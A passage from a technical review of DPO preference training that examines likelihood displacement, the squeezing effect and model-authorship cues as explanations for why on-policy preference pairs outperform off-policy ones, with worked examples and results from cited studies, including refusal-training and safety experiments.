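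Forgetting can also lower scores on the chat benchmarks that researchers use to compare preference methods. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval before Chen and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. It won 11.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 41.2% after reinforcement learning. Preference datasets usually resemble chat more closely than these questions do, so training on preference data probably causes less forgetting, but an off-policy run could still score worse partly because the model lost abilities.

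Provenance cues can't explain the forgetting in the supervised runs, because those runs trained on single responses, with no rejected response that the model could distinguish by author. If the same effect occurs in preference training, on-policy pairs would keep some advantage even over pairs in which both responses came from the same unrelated model.

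## Loss of probability on the preferred response

The forgetting experiments measured what training does to a policy's other abilities. Likelihood displacement concerns the preferred responses in the training data itself. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues measure it by the average log-probability of those responses, which falls even though the loss improves:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y_w\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y_w\mid x)$$

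The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suspect it is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO still improves models there. So displacement can explain the on-policy advantage only if it happens more often, or does more damage, when the pairs are off-policy.

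### Why the preferred response ought to rise

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for how DPO changes a policy that stores a separate score for each response. A DPO step raises a response's score if the response wins a larger share of comparisons in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if the share is smaller.

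At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so the predicted win rate for every response is 50%. DPO therefore raises the probability of a response that wins 60% of its comparisons. If training later pushes that response's predicted win rate to 70%, DPO starts lowering its probability.

In most datasets, each preferred response appears in one pair and wins it, so its share of wins is 100%. A sigmoid always predicts less than 100%, so the condition implies that every training step should raise the response's probability and that displacement should not occur.

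The proof leaves out the effect that training on one response has on another. Its conclusion that responses absent from the data keep exactly the same probability can't be right in general, because probabilities have to add up to one. Kim, Bai and colleagues studied how training on one response affects others in a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, and so did a response with a similar meaning. The rejected response became less likely, and most others hardly changed. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

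### Displacement through shared features

Razin and colleagues found that displacement doesn't need a batch. One prompt with one-token responses is enough.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score, which goes into the softmax, is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden vector. DPO widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected tokens by moving the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

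In an invented example with three possible tokens, the preferred token has the output vector (1, 0), the rejected token has (1, −1), and a third token, which appears nowhere in the data, has (0, 2). The preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's is (0, 1). Moving the hidden vector one unit in that direction leaves the preferred token's score unchanged, lowers the rejected token's by 1 and raises the third token's by 2. The table shows the probabilities after steps of different lengths, with the output vectors held fixed and β = 0.1.

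| Length of step | Preferred | Rejected | Third | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.598 |

The loss keeps improving, but the preferred token's probability rises only at first. The preferred and rejected tokens have the same first coordinate, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The third token has a larger component than either of them along the remaining direction. The small gain after a short step may also explain why a single step on a single pair looked harmless in the experiment by Kim, Bai and colleagues.

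Razin and colleagues produced the same effect in real models, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Among the tokens that gained most |
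|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The first row is benign. In the other three rows, the two trained tokens have similar meanings, and part of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Output vectors encode meaning, so subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what the two share, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

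For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues analysed them with a simplification that treats each hidden vector as a free parameter. The analysis led to a measure of how alike two responses are from the model's point of view, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

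$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point the same way. The second subtracts the preferred response's overlap with itself. If $H_w$ is (3, 0), a rejected response with a sum of (4, 1) scores 12 − 9 = 3, while one with a sum of (1, 3) scores 3 − 9 = −6. The theory predicts more displacement from the first pair.

To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES score, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Training on high-scoring pairs greatly lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier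 work had proposed as the cause, did not predict displacement.

The score partly measures length. Hidden vectors in current models nearly always have positive dot products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the first part of the formula. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version when they filtered data.

### Training that weakened refusals

In their main experiment, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both had the same label. Each model was then trained with DPO on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse more often.

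After preference training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. Both models had refused most of the requests before training, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusals in general, much as preferring "No" to "Never" moved it to "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that training only on pairs of two non-refusals did similar harm.

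Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores reversed the result, and refusal rates rose. The filter still worked when it kept 15% of the pairs, but not when it kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, so the filter mostly keeps pairs of this kind.

The experiment also included "gold" pairs, with responses from a variety of other models and labels from people. Training on these pairs caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. Pairs from other models therefore did better than pairs from the model itself, the reverse of the usual ranking. The comparison is loose because the labels, and probably the share of contrasting pairs, also differed. Still, the experiment shows that sampling both responses from the policy does not by itself prevent displacement, at least when the sampling is done only once, before training.

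### Squeezing from an improbable rejected response

The second mechanism needs no shared features. It comes from the softmax and the negative gradient.

A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one response subtracts from that response's score. It also adds to each response's score an amount proportional to the response's current probability, so likely responses gain the most. The next table shows the effect of a step of size 1 against one response at a time, starting from invented probabilities.

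| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| After a step against C | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| After a step against A | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

C had almost no probability to lose, but pushing it down still raised A's probability by 0.08, and nearly all of that came from B. If B was a good answer, the policy became less likely to give it because of a correction that was hardly needed. Pushing down A, which the policy gives most of the time, moved probability to B instead.

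In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) calls this loss of probability the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent. Ren developed the analysis with Danica Sutherland. The effect is stronger when the model's distribution is more peaked and the rejected response is less likely.

A complete DPO pair is less dangerous than the table suggests. If B is preferred, C is rejected, and both come from the same softmax, the side effects of raising B and lowering C cancel. Only B's and C's own scores change, and B's probability rises from 0.29 to 0.53. But in a long response, each token has its own softmax, which depends on the text before it. After the two responses diverge, their tokens come from different softmaxes, so the side effects only partly cancel. Squeezing can therefore be serious in language models, but the one-softmax arithmetic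 doesn't show how serious.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response while training small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on fixed datasets. The preferred response, the rejected one and rephrasings of both all ended up less likely. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token after each prefix of the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Probability was concentrating on outputs that were already likely, which may be why heavily trained DPO models sometimes repeat themselves.

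They then tried making the rejected responses more likely before DPO, by fine-tuning on both responses in every pair instead of only the preferred one. The model fine-tuned on both was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons against the model fine-tuned only on preferred responses. After both models had four passes of the same DPO training, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. Both runs used the same pairs from the same sources, so this gain doesn't come from removing provenance cues. It supports the idea that improbable rejected responses do harm, although the extra fine-tuning also trained the model on more text.

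*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis for models that take images as well as text. It traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still too much. With β = 0.1, the gap between the two log-ratios has to reach 30 before the weight falls to about a tenth of its starting value. If that gap came entirely from the rejected response, the response would by then be about ten trillion times less likely than under the reference policy.

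### What the two mechanisms predict for on-policy pairs

Squeezing does less harm with on-policy pairs because the policy's own rejected responses contain fewer very unlikely tokens. Squeezing acts on one token at a time, so it depends on the probability of each token and not on that of the whole response, which is low for any 100-token response, even one the policy has just written. A log-probability of −60 over 100 tokens corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.55. If another model's response has a log-probability of −150, the typical token probability is 0.22, and some tokens will be far less likely than that.

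Samples from the policy lose their advantage as training continues. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response at every pass, so a response that was likely when the policy wrote it becomes unlikely, and DPO keeps lowering its probability. New samples avoid this. That would fit the DeepMind team's finding that pairs from an online run lost most of their value when the team shuffled their order. Which model wrote the responses couldn't explain that result, because shuffling didn't change the responses.

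Shared features are a reason to expect more loss from on-policy pairs, because two samples from one policy tend to be more alike than responses from two different sources, and Razin and colleagues found similar pairs the most harmful. On-policy sampling thus weakens one mechanism and strengthens the other, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. It presumably depends on the task. A policy that already refuses 95% of the time will mostly write two refusals, while its two answers to an open question may differ a good deal.

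Repeated sampling could still correct displacement if a labeller rejects the responses that gained probability once the policy generates them. When a policy refuses some request 95% of the time, only 9.5% of its pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) contrast a refusal with a non-refusal. If displacement cuts the refusal rate to 50%, half of the new pairs do. Razin and colleagues sampled only once, so their experiment didn't test this correction.

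A pair of responses from one unrelated model should do badly on both counts, because the rejected response is likely to be improbable under the policy and the two responses may be alike.

### Improbable preferred responses

Some arguments for on-policy data locate the problem in the preferred response instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *P²-DPO* that DPO can't learn from a preferred response that the reference policy almost never gives. They reason that the implicit reward goes to infinity as the reference probability in its denominator goes to zero. DPO gives little weight to pairs that already have a large reward gap, so the gradient vanishes for the responses the model could learn the most from.

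The policy and the reference model assign equal probabilities when DPO starts, so even a response with a log-probability of −200 has an implicit reward of 0. The sigmoid in DPO's weight is 0.5, just as it is for a response with a log-probability of −20. The argument depends on the reference probability going to zero while the policy's probability stays fixed, so it doesn't apply at the start of training. The gradient on individual tokens is, if anything, larger for the less likely response, because raising a token with probability $p$ changes its score in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.99 for a token at 0.01 and 0.5 for a token at 0.5.

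The gradient is present at the start of training and shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −200 to −170 and leaves that of the rejected response unchanged. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the preferred response is now 3, and the gradient's weight is about a tenth of its initial value. The loss on this pair is now low, although the policy still has no realistic chance of writing the preferred response. An improbable preferred response may therefore have little direct effect on what the policy writes, because the DPO loss depends on how probabilities change relative to the reference policy, not on how high they are.

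Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a measure of the mismatch between preference pairs and the base model. It averaged −58.5 for pairs from an existing dataset, and 68% of those pairs had negative values. The average was positive for both kinds of pair that they generated from the model. These results confirm a mismatch but don't measure the gradient. Zhang and colleagues had also filtered their own pairs by how much more likely the reference model made the preferred response.

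### Remedies and what they leave open

If displacement is the main reason off-policy pairs do worse, preventing it should make them nearly as good as on-policy ones. The simplest remedy adds a supervised term to the loss, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pulls the preferred response up and pushes the rejected one down with a weight of 0.05 each. Adding a supervised term with weight α = 0.05 doubles the upward pull without changing the downward push. As the gap between the two responses widens, DPO's weight shrinks but the supervised term's weight stays the same.

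DPOP, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when it has to. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid if the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The invented pair from the explanation of DPO had a loss of 0.313 whether the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −60 to −57 or fell to −66. With λ = 50, the DPOP loss is still 0.313 when the log-probability rises, but about 29 when it falls.

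Several papers offer further remedies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Its regularizer keeps the likelihood of preferred responses roughly steady under DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the type of divergence used in DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes squeezing from two related patterns: a fall in the probability of both responses, and an especially steep fall in regions that were already improbable.

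Unlike these methods, filtering by CHES score discards data, at least 85% of it in the refusal experiment. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses may still carry useful local information, even if a loss based on their gap is the wrong way to extract it. Filtering still worked better than the supervised term in the refusal experiment. The supervised term stopped the fall in refusals, but the filtered data raised refusal rates further.

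Removing the negative gradient altogether would end squeezing, but it isn't a good remedy either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split DPO's update into the part that raises the probability of preferred responses and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. At many points in training, they measured whether each part moved the policy towards the responses the finished model would give. If squeezing dominated a whole run, the negative part should keep pushing towards the same favoured responses.

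That happened when they trained on negative examples alone, but mostly not in DPO. On new prompts from the training distribution, the positive part contributed most to the final responses. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part contributed more early in training, and the negative part did later. Each part worked against the final responses while the other contributed more, yet removing the negative part early, or the positive part late, lowered the win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opposing part usefully restrains training, and they warn against explaining a whole DPO run by the effect of one negative step. A version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval.

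These gains show that DPO handles probability badly in ways that better methods can partly fix. They are little evidence about the on-policy advantage, because Wang and colleagues, like Ren and Sutherland, compared their method with ordinary DPO. A better test would run DPO with and without a remedy on both off-policy and on-policy pairs. If displacement explains the advantage, the remedy should help the off-policy run much more and close most of the gap. If it helps both runs equally, the scores will rise but the gap will remain. The refusal experiment is a reason not to assume the first outcome, since it needed the supervised term even on pairs generated by the model itself.

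A supervised term can keep the probability of preferred responses from falling, but it also makes the policy imitate them. If another model wrote those responses, the policy picks up that model's style along with its good answers. Ordinary DPO can have a similar effect because its update follows the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. When different models wrote the two, part of that difference comes from authorship, and the update can raise the probability of any response that shares features with the preferred author's writing, whether or not the response is good.

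## Cues that reveal which model wrote a response

The argument that a policy learns authorship instead of quality has four premises:

1. The text of a response shows which model wrote it.
2. In the training pairs, one model wrote more of the preferred responses and another wrote more of the rejected ones.
3. Training picks up whatever separates the two models' writing, because doing so lowers the loss.
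4. The learned rule fails once authorship no longer goes along with quality.

After training, the policy writes every response itself, so authorship can't separate its good responses from its bad ones.

### A cue that fits the data first

A small logistic model shows how a cue can crowd out quality. The model scores responses on two features, source style and quality, with weights $w_s$ and $w_q$ that start at zero. In every training pair, the preferred response leads by 4 on source style and by 1 on quality. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the source cue is more prominent. The loss is

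$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(4w_s + w_q)}\right)$$

Each small step of gradient descent raises $w_s$ four times as much as $w_q$. The table compares this training with training on pairs that differ only in quality. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Training time | Loss, with cue | Source weight | Quality weight, with cue | Loss, no cue | Quality weight, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
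| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.496 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.172 | 1.67 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.017 | 4.04 |

By time 6 the cue has brought the loss close to zero, so the gradient is tiny and the quality weight hardly grows any further. When two responses by the same author differ by 1 in quality, the model trained with the cue gives the better one a 57% chance of winning, compared with 84% for the model trained without it. If the better response comes from the author whose responses were always rejected, the gap in scores is 0.27 − 4 × 1.08 = −4.05, and its chance of winning falls to 1.7%.

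The model still learns something about quality, and how much depends on how prominent the cue is. If the preferred response led by only 1 on source style, the quality weight at time 6 would be 1.18. The argument therefore holds only if such cues exist and are easy for a language model to pick up.

### Recognizing a model from its text

There is strong evidence that a response's text reveals which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3) and fine-tuned a text classifier to identify which model wrote each response. The classifier was right on 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

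They then removed parts of the text and trained the classifier again.

| What remained of each response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

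Word choice alone is enough to tell which model wrote most responses. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". But accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrasing and translation replaced much of the wording, so the models' responses also differ in content.

Controlling length and format does little to hide which model wrote a response. For four open models of similar size, the accuracy of identifying the model was 96.3% on ordinary responses. It fell to 93.0% when the models were instructed to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they were instructed to use plain text without lists or bold type.

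Models from one family are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When one model wrote all the responses with different sampling settings, accuracy was at most 59.6%. Using one model to write both responses in a pair therefore removes nearly all of these cues, even if the developer varies the settings to get more diverse responses.

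Fine-tuning can also pass one model's style to another. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on responses from a Llama model and another on responses from a Gemma model, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. A policy fine-tuned on another model's text will therefore write more like that model, which makes it harder to separate the effect of which model wrote a response from the effect of how closely the response resembles the policy's own writing.

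### How well authorship predicts the label

A style is useless as a shortcut unless it predicts which response won. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well it does when one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one. Let $p_c$ be the share of the first model's responses that contain some feature, such as headings, and $p_r$ the same share for the second model. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when both responses or neither have it, picks the right response with probability

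$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If the first model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the second in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because every pair comes from the same two models.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a cue. Suppose one model uses headings in 90% of its answers about mathematics and 10% of its answers about code, while the other does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and code prompts, both models use headings equally often overall. Within each subject, however, headings are enough to identify which model wrote a response 90% of the time, and a language model can easily classify prompts by subject.

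When a judge compares responses from a pool of models, each model writes some of the preferred responses and some of the rejected ones, so differences between the models partly cancel. A difference in some feature cancels completely only if that feature is unrelated to both quality and the judge's taste. If the judge likes headings, responses with headings will win more often even when one model wrote every response, so using a single model doesn't remove every superficial cue.

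Curci and colleagues measured some of these cues. In a dataset built from many models and an AI judge, the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs. This rose to 82% when Qwen 3 4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones, and to 87% for a pair of Gemma 2 models. Pairs of OLMo 2 models showed no such bias. But formatting still separated preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems in two datasets, one from an OLMo 2 pair and one from another pair of models. A simple classifier that used 11 formatting features and ignored length ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83% of the time in one dataset and 100% in the other.

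### Training on a cue that predicts the label

Song, Park and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Source Preference in the Wild* that DPO uses such a cue even when every label is correct. They trained three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose between two products for a shopper. The preferred response always picked the product that better met the shopper's requirements. Each product carried the name of an invented website. Depending on the version of the 5,000 training pairs, a particular website offered the better product 80%, 50% or 20% of the time.

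They tested the models on products that met the requirements equally well. The website should then make no difference, and before training it didn't.

| How often the website had the better product in training | How often the trained models chose it in the test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% |

Training gave weight both to whether a product met the requirements, which predicted every label, and to the website, which predicted only 80% of them. The same method could undo an existing preference. Before DPO, the models chose Amazon over three other real websites in 54% to 63% of tied comparisons, and balanced training reduced that to 50% to 52%.

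The test shows that the models learned a source preference, but it doesn't measure how strong that preference is. In a tie, even a small weight on the website decides the choice, as the source weight would in the logistic example. The source is also a website name printed beside the product, which is easier to notice than a writing style spread over a whole response. The experiment didn't vary who wrote the responses, so it supports the shortcut argument only by analogy.

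Another experiment varied a feature of the writing itself, the number of sections with bold headings. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran DPO on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with pairs in which the preferred response had three such sections and the rejected one had two. This raised the model's average from 5.9 sections per response to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Supervised training on the three-section responses lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three sections left it at 6.1.

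This experiment was meant to teach the model a preference about headings, but DPO would treat a difference in headings the same way if it came from who wrote the responses. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between preferred and rejected responses, far past anything in the data, whereas copying the preferred responses would have reduced the number of headings. Even a slight stylistic difference between two authors could therefore have a large effect on the policy.

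### Safety training on pairs from several models

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to refuse harmful requests, found the largest gap between mixed-generator and single-generator data. The models were two versions of Mistral 7B, two of Qwen 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety, and then DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, with response pairs built using one of seven recipes.

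In three recipes, the policy's own response was always the rejected one. The preferred response came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the original dataset, where human annotators had chosen it. (In SafeRLHF, the annotators chose between responses that models had written.) In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a set generated by the policy alone, by the six models in the study, or by those six and five stronger ones. The last recipe used the dataset's original pairs with their human labels.

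The researchers tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5.

| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over policy's own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
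| GPT-4o over policy's own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Larger model over policy's own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Best and worst from six models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Best and worst of policy's own | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

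Pairs written entirely by the policy gave the lowest rate for every model. With 100 requests, a rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.10 is far too large to be chance. The differences between the policy's own pairs and the best pooled data are less certain. For Qwen 2 7B, the rates are 0.27 and 0.30, a difference of three requests. The overall pattern was the same on a second set of harmful prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

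The most useful comparison for the shortcut argument is between two attack success rates for Llama 2 7B. Training on the original pairs, which came entirely from other models, gave a rate of 0.22. The human-chosen recipe kept the responses that annotators had preferred but replaced the rejected ones with the policy's own, and the rate rose to 0.51. If closeness to the policy were all that mattered, the rate should have fallen, because half the responses now came from the policy. But the replacement also made authorship a perfect predictor of the label.

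However, it also changed the labels. Annotators compared the two responses in the original pairs, while the new recipe marked the policy's response as rejected without comparing it with anything. If the policy had already refused a request, DPO trained it against that refusal. All three recipes with this flaw did badly, and worse than every recipe in which a person or a reward model compared the responses. Poor labels could explain much of the gap even if the model learned no shortcut.

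The quality of the preferred responses is a less likely explanation. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends mainly on this quality. If so, GPT-4o should have been a good source of preferred responses, but it gave some of the worst results.

Likelihood displacement may have contributed too, though the evidence conflicts. In the refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, only the model's own pairs did harm, but Wang, Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Most of the model's own pairs in the refusal experiment contained two refusals, which may explain the difference. Choosing the best and worst of several responses from a less heavily trained model should produce more pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies.

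Wang, Chen and colleagues checked the training for signs of a shortcut. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas with the policy's own pairs it declined slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the policy's with almost no overlap, but the preferred and rejected responses in the policy's own pairs overlapped considerably.

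Both results look like the logistic example, in which learning a prominent cue removes most of the loss early. But a large, real difference in quality would also be easy to classify and would lower the loss quickly. Across all the models and recipes, attack success was lowest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well. It was higher when the pairs were very hard to separate, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety or because the labels were inconsistent. Separability alone therefore can't identify a bad dataset, since some separability comes from the difference that training is supposed to teach.

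They also tried removing three suspected cues from the human-chosen recipe, which had an attack success rate of 0.51 before any changes.

| Change to the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Average lengths matched | 0.49 |
| Formatting artifacts removed | 0.60 |
| Only pairs with equal relevance scores kept | 0.53 |

None of these changes made the model safer, so the formatting artifacts and the differences in average length and relevance were not the main cause. But removing them would leave most of the evidence of which model wrote each response. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the model more than 90% of the time after similar controls for length and format. The remaining cues could still have caused the harm, as could the labels or the mismatch between the preferred responses and the policy.

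The harm appeared only in safety. When general prompts replaced the safety prompts, the recipes gave nearly equal average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Those benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, so they are poor at detecting changes in how a model writes. The averages also obscure some losses. Mistral v0.3 scored 0.47 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the original pairs, but only 0.37 when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses. A gain on another benchmark offset most of that loss.

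### Gains from pairs labelled by author

A perfect link between author and label does not always ruin training. Delta learning, the method behind the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data, works even though it always treats the stronger model's response as preferred, without comparing the responses. Geng and colleagues tested it on the Tülu 3 8B checkpoint from before preference training. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks.

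| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's own dataset, from larger models with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 |

Training on the Llama pairs raised the policy's score on school mathematics problems from 76.0 to 81.5. The Llama model that wrote the preferred responses scored only 75.7, so the policy did more than imitate it. The direction of the labels also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 on eight benchmarks when it learned to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model, and fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed.

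In 80.5% of these pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model wins, so authorship was a fairly good guide to quality. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o weakened the link between author and label but brought no improvement. This is only weak evidence against a strong shortcut effect, because authorship still predicted about 80% of the labels, and a correlation of that size was enough to create a source preference in the shopping experiment.

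Among all 21 combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models, the gains generally grew with the difference in quality, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The policy got worse in only two combinations, where the 72B model's responses were preferred to the 32B or 14B model's. The probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell in these runs, so Geng and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement.

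Strong cues combined with little difference in quality would also fit the results. In Sun and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, the 72B model was easy to tell from the 32B model (84.8%) and the 14B model (85.5%). The 32B and 14B models were hard to tell apart (63.1%), and pairing them did no harm. Two bad combinations are too few to show which explanation is right.

Geng and colleagues also prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the preferred teacher and the rejected teacher. The difference between the teachers points partly in the correct direction whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, even if both teachers are poor. The student improves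 if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. With cosines of 0.7 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, the first term is 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.102, so training helps as long as $s$ is below about 0.15. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, which makes $s$ small for most pairs of teachers.

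The theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts. Models trained on similar text may share habits, which would make their errors related. The proof also uses a simplified loss without the sigmoid, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the gap between responses grows. In the logistic example, that shrinking keeps the quality weight low.

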